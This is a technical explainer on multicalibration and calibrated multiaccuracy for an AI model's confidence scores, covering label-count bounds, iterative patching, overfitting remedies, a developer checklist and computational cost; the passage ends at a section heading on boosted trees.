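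2. The switch comes at a different point for each score, so this seems to require *m* groups, one for each possible cut. In fact, far fewer will do. Any stretch from the start of the list splits into blocks whose lengths are powers of two, so the first 11 kinds are a block of eight, a block of two and a block of one. Each block gets a code of pluses and minuses that barely resembles the other blocks' codes, and each position in the code defines two groups, the kinds marked plus and the kinds marked minus. Weighted sums of these groups approximate every cut. The number of groups grows only as the fourth power of log *m*.
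3. On these groups, the average distance between the scores and the true accuracies is at most 6(1 + log₂ *m*) times the multicalibration error. If the error is small enough, anyone can read the hidden rises off the scores by choosing the staircase that fits them best. The proof allows only staircases that differ from one another in many places, so a few poor scores don't spoil the reading.
4. A learner that meets the standard has therefore discovered about *m* hidden facts. Each depends on a difference in accuracy of about 1/*m*, which takes about *m*² labels to detect, and the labels are spread over *m* kinds of question. The total is about *m*³.

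When ε is below roughly 1/*m*, the number of labels needed to meet the standard grows as ε^-3. This holds for any method, including one that adds randomness to its scores.

Calibrated multiaccuracy is less restrictive, but *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* describes a conflict between its two requirements. Calibration is easiest with few confidence values, because each then has many labels, while multiaccuracy may require many values to follow how accuracy varies. A single graded test, such as a question's difficulty rating, is enough to create this conflict. Under calibrated multiaccuracy, however, such a test forces the confidence values close to the truth only at a coarser scale, so the learner must estimate about 1/√ε accuracies instead of 1/ε.

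The assistant needs still more labels if they are marks instead of right-or-wrong judgements and it must predict more than the average mark. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that predicting *k* linked quantities takes about ε^-(k+2) labels. An assistant that states an expected mark and the typical distance from it would need about ε^-4 labels, or 160,000 at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants. It can't reduce this number by predicting only the spread. Suppose one essay always earns 1 mark and another always earns 2. The variance is zero for each essay but 0.25 for the two together, so no prediction of variance alone can be right for each essay and for the pair.

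### When a few groups cost less

The staircase needs more groups as ε shrinks. If the list of groups stays fixed, a much simpler method needs fewer labels once ε is small enough. With *k* groups, every answer has one of at most 2^k patterns of membership, such as "law and Spanish but not medicine". The learner estimates the accuracy for each pattern and states that estimate as its confidence in every answer with that pattern. This takes about 2^k/ε² labels, so halving the target error multiplies the number of labels by four instead of eight.

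| Overlapping groups | Possible patterns | 2^k/ε² at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 320,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 640,000 |
| 7 | 128 | 1,280,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10.5 billion |

The general rate at ε = 0.01 is a million labels, so on these figures the simple method needs fewer labels when there are up to six overlapping groups. At ε = 0.05, it needs fewer with up to four. The actual cutoffs depend on constants that these rates omit.

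The number of patterns matters more than the number of groups. Twenty disjoint domains produce only 20 patterns, so the hand budget for them was manageable. When groups overlap, many combinations will be rare or impossible, so a developer should count the patterns that occur before ruling this method out.

However, this method is the domain-average loophole again, with finer domains, and it discards whatever the assistant's original confidence revealed about individual answers.

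### From ε^-7 to ε^-3

Researchers took several years to find a method that matches the lower bound. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm repeatedly finds a cell with the wrong score and corrects it. The number of labels it needs grows as 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance within each group and γ is the smallest protected group's share of all answers. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the algorithm needs about 32 times as many labels.

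A good part of their analysis concerns reusing labels. Each correction changes some scores and therefore which answers belong to which cell, so the cells that the algorithm checks later depend on labels it has already used. If it kept checking against the same labels, it could fit chance patterns in them and appear to do better than it had. Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would be safe, but by their estimate the number of labels would then grow as 1/(α⁶γ⁶), so groups a tenth the size would need a million times as many. To reuse labels safely, they used differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single label affects the result much.

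*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* compares this algorithm with later ones by converting the results to the average absolute gap. A group with less than a fraction ε of all answers can't add more than ε to that measure, so setting both α and γ near ε is enough. The algorithm then needs on the order of ε^-7 labelled answers.

The next advance came from online learning, in which a method goes through the labelled answers one at a time, scoring each before seeing its label and then adjusting its scoring rule. To score a new answer, it picks one of its past rules at random. This approach needs ε^-4 labelled answers in a 2022 paper by Gupta and co-authors, and ε^-3 in a similar conversion of a 2025 algorithm by Noarov and co-authors. The best method without random scores, from a 2023 paper by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, needed about ε^-6 until Noarov and Roth matched the ε^-3 rate in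 June 2026.

| Method | Growth | At ε = 0.1, before constants | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | ε^-7 | 10,000,000 | Fixed |
| Gupta and co-authors | ε^-4 | 10,000 | Random |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | ε^-6 | 1,000,000 | Fixed |
| Noarov and co-authors, after conversion | ε^-3 | 1,000 | Random |
| Noarov and Roth | ε^-3 | 1,000 | Fixed |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods because their designers were aiming at other measures of error. Two later methods need even more labelled answers after conversion to the same measure, on the order of ε^-8 and ε^-10.

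The best rate comes from choosing the number of confidence values, *K*, to balance two errors. Rounding scores to *K* values adds an error of up to 1/(2K), and having only *n* labels adds an error of about √(K/n). Keeping both near ε takes about 1/ε values and 1/ε³ labels. With ten values, rounding alone can add an error of up to 0.05, which more labels won't remove.

### Fixed scores and random ones

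If an assistant's confidence scores are random, a paralegal who asks the same question twice may get the same answer with 60% confidence the first time and 80% the second, which would puzzle her. Noarov and Roth object to random scores because they make a predictor harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce, and because two identical people can receive different predictions. Making each random choice once, in advance, and keeping it can fail as a remedy, as they show with a small example.

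In this example, an assistant is asked two questions equally often, and it always gets the first wrong and the second right. It scores its answer to the first at 1/3 two-thirds of the time and at 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. A third of the answers scored 1/3 are correct, and two-thirds of those scored 2/3 are correct, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives each question a fixed score, either 1/3 or 2/3, its ECE will be at least 1/6.

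Here the developer can estimate the accuracies of both questions directly, as 0 and 1, because both come up so often. Very rare questions are also easy, because the errors from fixing thousands of separate choices mostly cancel. Questions in between are harder. At ε = 0.05, a question that makes up between roughly 0.01% and 5% of use is too common for its choice to have a negligible effect on the average, but too rare to estimate precisely from the labels available. Simply dividing questions into common and rare ones would take about ε^-5 labels.

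Noarov and Roth's method puts a confidence interval around the accuracy on each repeated question, and the interval shrinks as the question recurs. The random score must stay close to that interval, so the more often a question recurs, the less its score can vary when the method finally fixes it. For multicalibration, fixed scores therefore need no more labels than random ones, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

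This difficulty may be minor for most assistants. Long conversations rarely repeat word for word, so fixing the random choice for each one would do little harm. Short factual questions do repeat, but a developer can label the most common ones directly.

For calibrated multiaccuracy, by contrast, Lu and colleagues proved in November 2026 that fixed scores need more labels than random ones. A score of 0.73 can be randomly rounded to 0.7 in 70% of cases and 0.8 in the other 30%. This keeps the average at 0.73, so each group's average score is unchanged, and with a well-chosen grid the calibration errors at neighbouring values largely cancel. Rounding to K confidence values then adds an error of only about 1/K² instead of 1/K, so fewer values are enough.

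This trick doesn't work for fixed scores. Rounding them requires putting answers into categories and giving each category its average score, which can shift the groups' average scores. Lu and colleagues show that the number of labels needed then grows as (log of the number of groups)^(1/3) × ε^(-8/3), unless there are very few or extremely many groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the method that achieves this rate in a run of about 24 hours.

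With 35 groups, this term is about 2.5 times the corresponding one for random scores at ε = 0.05, and 3.3 times at ε = 0.01. The unknown constants could easily make a bigger difference, so a developer has little reason to accept random scores just to save labels. The saving over multicalibration also shrinks as the number of groups grows, and it disappears when the logarithm of that number reaches 1/ε, where all these rates are ε^-3. At ε = 0.05 that takes about 485 million groups, so this matters only for classes too large to list, which also require more computation.

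### What the rates mean for a real budget

The rates are a good guide to which demands require many more labels. Going from 35 groups to 350 raises the group term at ε = 0.05 from about 1,400 to 2,300, while halving ε raises the main term from 8,000 to 64,000. A developer with a fixed number of labels should therefore be more willing to add common groups than to promise twice the precision. Rare groups are an exception because the error formula allows larger errors for them.

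This slack makes the table easy to misread. Keeping the average gap to 5 percentage points within a domain that has 5% of all answers requires an ε of 0.0025, not 0.05, and the ε^-3 rate then gives 64 million labels. The hand calculation gave 49,200 for 20 such domains. The rate gives a much larger figure because it covers the worst possible arrangement of overlapping groups, and disjoint domains are about the easiest arrangement. The hand calculation is the better choice for a short list of domains with little overlap.

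The lower bound also does not prove that any particular assistant needs a million labels, and the table does not show the minimum number needed for a target of 0.05. With the constants in the published proof, the smallest staircase allowed has 16 kinds of question and applies only to targets below about four millionths. The construction also requires about 248,000 groups, but 16 kinds of question have only 65,536 possible subsets, so many of the groups would be duplicates. A more careful proof could probably improve these figures a lot, and none of this affects the growth rate.

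A developer also starts with more than the theory assumes, because the finished model already gives scores that may need only a simple correction in most groups. Real accuracies are also unlikely to follow a worst-case staircase pattern. To test whether more labels would help, the developer can fit the correction on a quarter of the labels, then half, then all of them, and measure the error on separate answers each time. If the error in a group is still falling, more labels for that group are worth buying. If it has levelled off above the target, the developer probably needs finer confidence values or a better way of dividing the answers.

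## Fitting the correction step by step

After choosing the groups and paying for the labels, a developer corrects the scores, usually by post-processing. Post-processing changes each score before the user sees it, without changing the model.

### Why fixing one domain can break another

If no answer belonged to two domains, the developer could correct each domain separately by replacing each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value. Detommaso and colleagues point out that this works only because the domains don't overlap. Okoroafor adds that it also fails when there are too many groups to list, such as the groups defined by all small decision trees.

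The law-and-medicine example has four equally common kinds of question. The assistant is right 80% of the time on questions about law only, about medicine only and about neither, but 40% of the time on questions about both, such as malpractice claims. Suppose it starts by stating 0.7 confidence for every question.

Overall accuracy in law is 0.6, so the developer sets the confidence of every law answer to 0.6. In medicine, the malpractice answers now have a confidence of 0.6 but are right 40% of the time, and the other answers have a confidence of 0.7 but are right 80% of the time. The developer changes these scores to 0.4 and 0.8, which makes medicine perfectly calibrated. But law is no longer calibrated, because its average confidence has dropped to 0.5 while its accuracy is 0.6. Confidence in the law answers that don't involve malpractice is 20 points too low.

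Working out both corrections in advance doesn't help either. Each domain needs 0.1 taken off, so a malpractice answer, which belongs to both, loses 0.2 and ends at 0.5. Average confidence in each domain is then 0.55, when it should be 0.6.

The obvious response is to go back and correct the confidence on legal questions again, then repeat the process until nothing needs correcting. The process does end, though that isn't obvious.

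### The basic procedure

Detommaso and colleagues give a version with four steps:

1. Round every score to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. In every cell, square the gap between the score and the observed accuracy, and multiply by the cell's share of all answers.
3. Take the cell with the largest result and replace its score with its observed accuracy, rounded to the grid.
4. Work out the cells again, since some answers have moved, and repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

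The original algorithm, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, differs slightly. It starts every score at 0.5 and corrects any sizeable cell that is too far off, without looking for the worst one first.

Here is a complete run on the example, with law, medicine and "all answers" as the groups. It assumes the developer has enough labels to observe each accuracy exactly, and it allows no remaining error. The last column is the average squared distance between the scores and the true accuracies.

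| Patch | Law only | Medicine only | Both | Neither | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.030 |
| 1. Law answers at 0.7 become 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| 2. Medicine answers at 0.6 become 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.015 |
| 3. Law answers at 0.6 become 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.005 |
| 4. All answers at 0.7 become 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

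At the start, law and medicine tie for the largest weighted error. Each holds half the answers and is off by 0.1, for a weighted error of 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, and the run happens to patch law first. "All answers" has no error, because 70% of them are right. After the first patch, the worst cell is medicine at 0.6, which contains only the malpractice answers. It holds a quarter of the answers and is off by 0.2, for a weighted error of 0.01.

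The last patch depends on having "all answers" as a group. Questions about neither domain belong to no other group, so without that group their scores would stay at 0.7 and the squared distance would stop at 0.0025.

The finished correction is this list of patches, which the developer's program applies in order to each new score. A malpractice answer goes from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.4, and a plain law answer goes from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.8. The order matters because applying patch 3 before patch 2 would leave malpractice answers at 0.8, twice their true accuracy.

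With a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure would have stopped before making any patches, because law's gASCE multiplied by its share of answers is only 0.005 at the start. Confidence on malpractice would have stayed 30 points too high.

### Why the procedure stops

Suppose a cell holds a share *s* of all answers, with score *v* and observed accuracy *a*. Within the cell, the differences between the labels *y* and their average *a* cancel out, so:

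average of (y − v)² = average of (y − a)² + (a − v)²

Replacing *v* with *a* removes the last term, so the Brier score over all answers falls by s(a − v)², the same weighted error that the procedure uses to pick the cell. A patch can worsen another group's calibration, as patch 2 did for law, but it always lowers the total squared error.

As with the reconciliation of two predictors, the process must end if every patch lowers the Brier score by at least some fixed amount. In the example, the score falls from 0.21 to 0.18, and the remaining 0.18 comes from not knowing which individual answers are right. A developer can't observe the squared distance in the table, because nobody knows the true accuracies, but can measure the Brier score, which falls by exactly the same amount.

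Rounding complicates the argument slightly. Let α be the tolerance, with about 1/α values on the grid. If a group is over the tolerance, its error is spread across at most about 1/α cells, so the worst cell contributes at least α²/2. Rounding that cell's new score to the grid loses at most α²/4 of this, so each round still gains at least α²/4. Detommaso and colleagues' theorem limits the procedure to fewer than 4/α² rounds. This worst-case limit is 400 rounds for a tolerance of 0.1 and 40,000 for 0.01. The example needed four.

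The same argument shows that multicalibration needn't reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if the correction changes a predictor's scores a great deal, it brings them closer to the true probabilities.

### One regression for multiaccuracy

A developer who needs only multiaccuracy can avoid the repetition. Detommaso and colleagues describe a method from earlier work that adds one adjustment per group to the original score:

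new score = old score + λ₁ × law + λ₂ × medicine + λ₃

Here "law" is 1 for law answers and 0 for others, "medicine" works the same way, and λ₃ applies to all answers. An ordinary regression finds the three adjustments that minimise the squared error.

At the minimum, the rate at which the squared error changes with each group's adjustment is zero. That rate is −2 × E[g(x)(y − p(x))], where *p(x)* is the new score. The expectation in this formula is the error that multiaccuracy limits, so that error must be zero for every group.

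In the example, the regression gives the multiaccurate scores from the earlier comparison of standards: 0.7 for law only and for medicine only, 0.5 for both and 0.9 for neither. One step reduces the squared distance from 0.030 to 0.010, a larger drop than two patches achieved, but the distance stays there because every score is still off by 0.1. Adding "law and medicine" as a fourth group would make the regression exact.

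In practice, a logistic regression is safer. It adjusts the log-odds, so the new scores stay between 0 and 1, and the same guarantee holds. With 35 groups it estimates 35 numbers, whereas patching may have to estimate 350 cells, so the regression is less likely to fit noise. It is probably the best place to start when labels are scarce.

Using a more powerful model instead of the correction may not reduce errors within groups. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a random forest (an average of many decision trees) often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger errors within groups. The linear model's advantage within groups came partly from the group indicators among its inputs, and its group errors grew when Ye and Li removed them.

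### Overfitting in small cells

The proof that every patch helps applies to the labelled answers used to fit it. On new answers, a patch helps only if the accuracy observed in the sample is closer to the cell's true accuracy than the old score was. For a cell with a true accuracy near 80%, these are the numbers of labels at which a patch breaks even on average:

| True gap between score and accuracy | Labels needed to break even |
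|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 2 points | 400 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply to a cell chosen before looking at the data. The procedure picks the cell with the largest apparent error, which is often a cell with an unlucky sample. Later patches also reuse labels from earlier ones.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use differential privacy as a safeguard when labels are reused. The procedure submits a cell's current score as a guess at the cell's accuracy. If the guess is close enough, the reply only confirms it. Otherwise, the reply is a slightly noisy estimate of the accuracy. Most checks only confirm the guess, so they reveal very little about the sample.

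Detommaso and colleagues saw the overfitting when they tried the basic procedure on four small open models and six sets of questions. On all six sets, its Brier score on new answers was worse than that of plain calibration without groups. They propose four remedies.

The first is to use larger cells. The basic procedure groups answers scored exactly *v*, but a cell can instead contain all of a group's answers scored at most *v*, or at least *v*. Perfect calibration on these larger cells implies it on the small ones. For example, if the errors cancel among answers scored at most 0.6, and also among those scored at most 0.7, they must cancel among those scored 0.7. Suppose a group has 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten values. Each ordinary cell has 100 answers, and its observed accuracy is typically off by 4 points. At every value, one of the two larger cells has at least 600 answers, with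 a typical error of 1.6 points.

Larger cells contain several different scores, so the second remedy replaces constant patches with linear ones. Suppose half of a cell's answers score 0.6 and are right 65% of the time, while the other half score 0.9 and are right 80% of the time. A constant patch would correct the average error by lowering every score by 2.5 points, which moves the 0.6 scores further from 0.65. A linear patch fits both a shift and a slope for the log-odds, so it can raise 0.6 to 0.65 and lower 0.9 to 0.8.

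The third remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some labelled answers for validation and stops adding patches when a new one no longer lowers the Brier score on them. Every patch lowers the score on the answers used for fitting, so one that doesn't lower it on the validation answers has probably fitted noise.

The last remedy is a minimum cell size. Detommaso and colleagues stop the whole procedure as soon as it selects a cell below the minimum. This seems a little hasty, because larger cells may still need correcting. For example, a cell with 1% of the answers and a gap of 50 points has a weighted error of 0.0025, so the procedure would select it before a cell with 20% of the answers and a gap of 10 points, whose weighted error is 0.002. If the first cell is below the minimum, the procedure would stop and leave the second uncorrected. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this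 by skipping small cells and continuing.

Detommaso and colleagues also tested the first two remedies separately. These are average Brier scores for three of the six sets. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration, no groups | 0.230 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| Basic procedure | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.208 |
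| Linear patches only | 0.260 | 0.342 | 0.224 |
| Larger cells only | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| All four remedies | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the larger cells. Linear patches alone made results worse on five of the six sets, because the scores in an ordinary cell are nearly equal and the slope fits mostly noise. The test didn't separate early stopping from the minimum cell size, so it is unclear how much each adds.

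Ye and Li's general version of the procedure has two further safeguards. It fits the candidate patches on one set of answers and chooses among them on another, so a patch isn't chosen just because it fitted its own sample well. It also lets the developer apply only part of each patch. Suppose a cell's score is 4 points off and its observed accuracy is typically 4 points off too. Applying the full patch then leaves the expected squared error unchanged, but applying half of it cuts that error in half. Smaller steps require more rounds, but they are usually worth it when cells are small.

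### Rounding only once

The basic procedure rounds the scores to a grid after every patch, so the developer has to choose the grid before starting, and a poor choice affects every iteration.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a method that rounds scores only at the end. Boosting builds a good predictor from many simple corrections. In each round, a learner takes the facts about each answer, such as its groups, along with its current score, and fits new scores that minimise the squared error over all answers. The process stops when a round lowers the squared error by less than a threshold, α. Since the squared error starts at 1 or less, the method makes at most 1/α updates. Finally, the developer divides the scale into *K* equal bins and gives every answer in a bin the bin's average score.

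The guarantee comes from the stopping rule. If some group still had a large error at some range of scores, the learner could have lowered the squared error by correcting it, and the process would have continued. This works only if the learner is able to make that correction, so the guarantee depends on what a single update can do:

| A single update can... | Guarantee | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
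| Shift the scores of a whole group | Multiaccuracy | √α |
| Shift a group's scores within one bin | Multicalibration after rounding | K√α + 1/K |
| Shift a group's scores up in some bins and down in others | Multicalibration after rounding | √α + 1/K |

The last two rows differ greatly. To get the error down to 0.1 with 20 bins, a learner that can adjust only one bin at a time needs a threshold of 0.00000625, which allows up to 160,000 updates. A learner that can adjust all the bins at once can use a threshold of 0.0025, which allows up to 400 updates.

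A learner that ignores the current score can get stuck. In one of Globus-Harris and Livni Navon's examples, accuracy is 40% for the lower half of a scale and 60% for the upper half, and the learner can fit only straight lines. The best line runs from 35% to 65%, and further rounds can't improve it. After rounding, the lowest scores are still about 5 points too low and the highest about 5 points too high.

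The final rounding is also necessary. Suppose each question has a rating between 0 and 1, and accuracy alternates between 10 points above the rating and 10 points below it across very narrow bands of ratings. A learner that fits a few straight lines can't follow this pattern, so its scores end up close to the ratings, and almost every exact score is wrong by about 10 points. Rounding puts many neighbouring bands into one bin, where their errors cancel.

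The idea of feeding the score back in comes from *MCGrad* (Tax, Perini and colleagues, 2025), which uses boosted decision trees at the scale of a large web company. It needs no list of groups because the trees search for regions where the original score is wrong. It takes small steps and stops early to limit overfitting. The evidence for it was mainly experimental. Later theory covered errors averaged over the possible tests, whereas Globus-Harris and Livni Navon's guarantee covers the worst error.

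The method is attractive in practice because a developer can fit the correction once and then try 10, 20 or 50 confidence values without refitting it. Their analysis doesn't guarantee that the method needs fewer labels than ordinary patching. A learner that can treat every bin differently is more complex and needs more labels to avoid overfitting.

### A checklist for the developer

**Splitting the data.**

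- Sample the labelled answers from real use where possible. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers only questions like those in the sample, and not questions that somebody has designed to defeat it.
- Leave out questions that the model saw in training, because its accuracy on them will be too high.
- Use about 60% of the labels to fit the patches, 20% to choose between them and decide when to stop, and 20% for a final test. Don't look at the test answers until the correction is finished.
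- Divide each rare group separately, so that all three parts contain enough of it.
- If a question occurs more than once, keep all its answers in the same part.

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) point out in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* that holding data back leaves small groups with even fewer training examples. This matters less for a finished assistant, but a developer who also wants to train the model on the labelled answers will have to choose between training on them and holding them back.

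**What to monitor.** After each patch, record:

- the Brier score on the fitting answers and on the validation answers
- the calibration error on the validation answers for every group that users are owed
- the number of labelled answers in the cell just patched
- the number of different confidence values still in use in each domain

The group figures are necessary because a patch that raises a group's Brier score by 0.05 raises the overall score by only 0.0005 if the group has 1% of the answers.

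Plain calibration and the group regression are also worth fitting on the same data for comparison. A 2024 study by Hansen and co-authors tested multicalibration methods, mostly on predictions from tables of data. According to Halevy and colleagues, it found that these methods were sensitive to their settings and worked best with very large datasets, and that plain calibration sometimes did nearly as well.

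**Signs of trouble.**

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The Brier score falls on the fitting answers but rises on the validation answers | Overfitting | Go back to the version with the best validation score |
| The procedure keeps selecting cells with a few dozen answers | Only noise is left to fit, or a rare group needs more labels | Raise the minimum cell size, or label more answers in that group |
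| Two overlapping groups keep reversing each other's patches | Answers in both groups behave differently from the rest | List the combination as a group |
| Every answer in a domain ends up with the same score | The groups don't separate right answers from wrong ones | Look for groups that do, such as features of the written reasoning |
| A different grid or random split gives very different scores | Too few labels for the number of cells | Use fewer confidence values, or the regression |
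| Plain calibration does as well on every group | The groups add nothing to the correction | Use plain calibration, and keep checking the groups |

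## What it costs in computation

Multicalibration takes computing resources to find the groups whose scores are wrong, store the patches that correct them, and score each new answer. The first two take very little when the list of groups is short. With the 35 groups suggested for a general assistant and 28,700 labelled answers, one pass over every group takes about a million additions, and even the worst case of 400 patches, for a tolerance of 0.1, takes a few seconds on a laptop. Each patch consists of a group, an old score and a new score, so all the patches fit in a few kilobytes. Scoring a new answer is also quick once its groups have been identified, but identifying them can require extra calls to a model.

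The search becomes difficult when there are too many groups to list. Suppose each question has 50 yes-or-no features. A computer can still check every group defined by the values of four features, because there are only about 3.7 million. But if groups are defined by decision trees that check three features in a row, each tree has seven places to put a feature and eight endpoints, each of which can be in or out of the group. There are about 200 trillion such trees, though some define the same group. Checking them all once, at a million trees a second, would take more than six years.

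The running time of the original algorithm, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, grows in proportion to the number of groups. The number of labels needed grows much more slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 35 groups to 200 trillion multiplies that logarithm by only about nine.

### Searching without a list

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid the list by turning the search into a standard problem called weak agnostic learning. Each group becomes a function *c(x)* that is 1 for answers in the group and −1 for the rest, and each answer gets a label between −1 and 1. The correlation between a group and the labels is the average of *c(x)* times the label.

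A weak agnostic learner has two parameters, ρ and a smaller τ. If some group in the class has a correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner returns a rule *h(x)*, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with them is above τ. It is "weak" because τ can be much smaller than ρ, and "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any group explains the labels well. The rule doesn't have to be one of the groups.

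A developer can use such a learner to find the next patch:

1. Make sure the scores are calibrated over all answers.
2. Choose a confidence value *v*. Give each answer with that score the label (*v* − *y*)/2, where *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Give all other answers the label 0.
3. Run the learner on these labels, and then on the same labels with their signs reversed.
4. If it returns a rule *h*, change the scores from *v* to *v* − η*h(x)*, where η is a small step. With reversed labels, add the step instead.
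5. Repeat for every confidence value until the learner finds nothing.

In the earlier example where the score was uninformative in law, answers with 80% confidence were right 70% of the time in law and 90% elsewhere. At that score, a right answer gets the label −0.1 and a wrong one gets 0.4, so the labels average 0.05 in law and −0.05 elsewhere. Answers with that score make up half of the total, so the group "law" has a correlation of 0.025 with the labels. If the learner returns that group, a step of 0.1 changes the scores to 0.7 in law and 0.9 elsewhere, which match the actual rates of right answers.

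The learner might instead return a rule such as "the answer mentions a court", which agrees with "law" on 80% of the answers in each half. The best step is now 0.06, and the scores become 0.74 and 0.86. These are closer to the true accuracies on average, and the next round can continue from there. Each update reduces the average squared distance between the scores and the true accuracies by an amount on the order of τ², so the number of updates is limited.

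### Why there is no general shortcut

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, no faster method can avoid agnostic learning, because anyone who can produce multicalibrated scores can also solve the agnostic learning problem.

Suppose half of all answers belong to some unknown group in the class. Answers in the group are right 70% of the time and the others 30% of the time, so group membership has a correlation of 0.4 with correctness. Perfectly multicalibrated scores must average 70% inside the group and 30% outside it. Consider a rule that predicts an answer is right whenever its score is above 50%. Because the scores are calibrated both inside and outside the group, this rule is correct at least 70% of the time, as often as a rule based on the group. Computing the scores therefore solves the learning problem without identifying the group.

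Approximate multicalibration gives a weaker guarantee. With a tolerance of α, the rule's correlation is at least ρ/4 − 4α. In this example, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a correlation of at least 0.06, so the rule is right at least 53% of the time, which is still enough for a weak learner.

Computer scientists consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some classes must grow as some power of the number of groups. In practice, developers use programs that fit decision trees or similar models. These programs often find good rules but aren't guaranteed to. If one misses a group, the scores for that group stay wrong and the developer gets no warning.

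Calibrated multiaccuracy takes less computation than multicalibration. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that a developer can achieve it with standard software for regression and calibration, using about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone. In one application from complexity theory, the goal is to find inputs on which a function is nearly impossible to predict. The construction based on multicalibration combines on the order of 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) simple functions, where δ measures how hard the function is to predict overall. Casacuberta and colleagues' construction, based on a weighted form of calibrated multiaccuracy, needs 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 10,000 functions instead of 10¹⁸.

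### The size of the corrected predictor

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor of size about s/(α⁴γ) always exists, where *s* is the size of the computation that decides whether an answer is in a group, α is again the tolerance, and γ is again the smallest group's share of all answers. The bound doesn't depend on the number of groups, so a rich class of groups doesn't necessarily require a huge predictor.

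The proof bounds the number of patches by showing that each one lowers the average squared distance between the scores and the true accuracies. The smallest cell the algorithm must correct holds about α²γ of all answers, and its score is off by about α, so each patch lowers that distance by at least about α²γ × α² = α⁴γ. The algorithm therefore makes at most about 1/(α⁴γ) patches, and each patch needs one copy of its group's test.

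When α and γ are both 0.1, the bound is 100,000 patches, ignoring constants. If each patch tests a three-step decision tree, scoring an answer takes about 300,000 simple operations, or roughly a millisecond. When α and γ are both 0.01, the bound rises to 10 billion patches, which would be impractical, though both bounds are worst cases.

### Paying for speed with labels

Okoroafor asked in October 2026 whether searching a class of groups without listing them also requires more labels. Here the learner can access the groups only through an ERM oracle. The learner sends the oracle answers with positive or negative weights, and the oracle returns the group with the largest weighted sum. This is equivalent to fitting a classifier to weighted data, which standard software is designed to do.

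The number of labels depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*, which is the size of the largest set of answers that the groups can split in every possible way. *d* can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, so it is at most 47 for the 200 trillion trees. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner that can list the class needs 1/ε³ + *d*/ε² labels. Okoroafor's algorithm, which uses the oracle, needs *d*/ε³, while earlier methods of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷.

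If *d* = 1/ε², the rates are ε^-4 with a list and ε^-5 with the oracle:

| Target error ε | VC dimension d | Labels if the learner lists the class | Labels with the oracle | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 168,000 | 3.2 million | 26 billion |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 101 million | 10 billion | 10^16 |

The algorithm needs extra labels because of how it handles the confidence values. A group's scores can be too high at some values and too low at others, and the group's error is the sum of the sizes of these gaps. To find the worst group, a learner could run a separate search for every combination of gap directions, but 21 confidence values give about two million combinations. Okoroafor replaces them with 64 fixed patterns, chosen so that at least one always matches the true directions reasonably well. An imperfect match can understate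 the error by a factor of up to √21, or about 4.6. Since the number of labels grows with the square of the precision, compensating for this takes up to 21 times as many labels. Searching all two million combinations avoids the extra labels but takes far more computation.

No method that relies on a reasonable number of oracle calls can do much better when *d* is at least about 1/ε. Okoroafor proves this with a class that contains an enormous number of random decoys and a few "planted" groups, which would reveal where the assistant's accuracy is slightly above or below average. Whatever weights the learner sends, some decoy almost certainly fits at least as well as every planted group, so the oracle returns the decoy. The learner therefore has to find about d/ε small differences in accuracy from labels alone, each of which takes about 1/ε² labels.

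This result doesn't show that multicalibration is hard for any class that a developer can write down. The difficult class depends on the hidden differences, and a full description of it would reveal them. A developer who protects all small decision trees over 50 known features has a full description of that class and might be able to exploit it. The proof also doesn't settle what happens when *d* is much smaller than 1/ε.

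The algorithm's predictor is large too. At ε = 0.1 and *d* = 100, it is an average of about 100,000 simpler predictors, each built from about 1,000 groups. Drawing one random score requires evaluating only one of them, but the developer has to store them all. A version with fixed scores also requires storing about 11,000 past answers. Even at a hundredth of a second per call, 100 million oracle calls would take 12 days on one processor. The result is therefore more useful for showing what is possible than as a method to deploy.

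Swap multicalibration costs more for rich classes. It requires about d/ε³ labels even with unlimited computation, and Okoroafor's oracle-based algorithm for it needs d/ε⁴.

### Boosted trees at Meta

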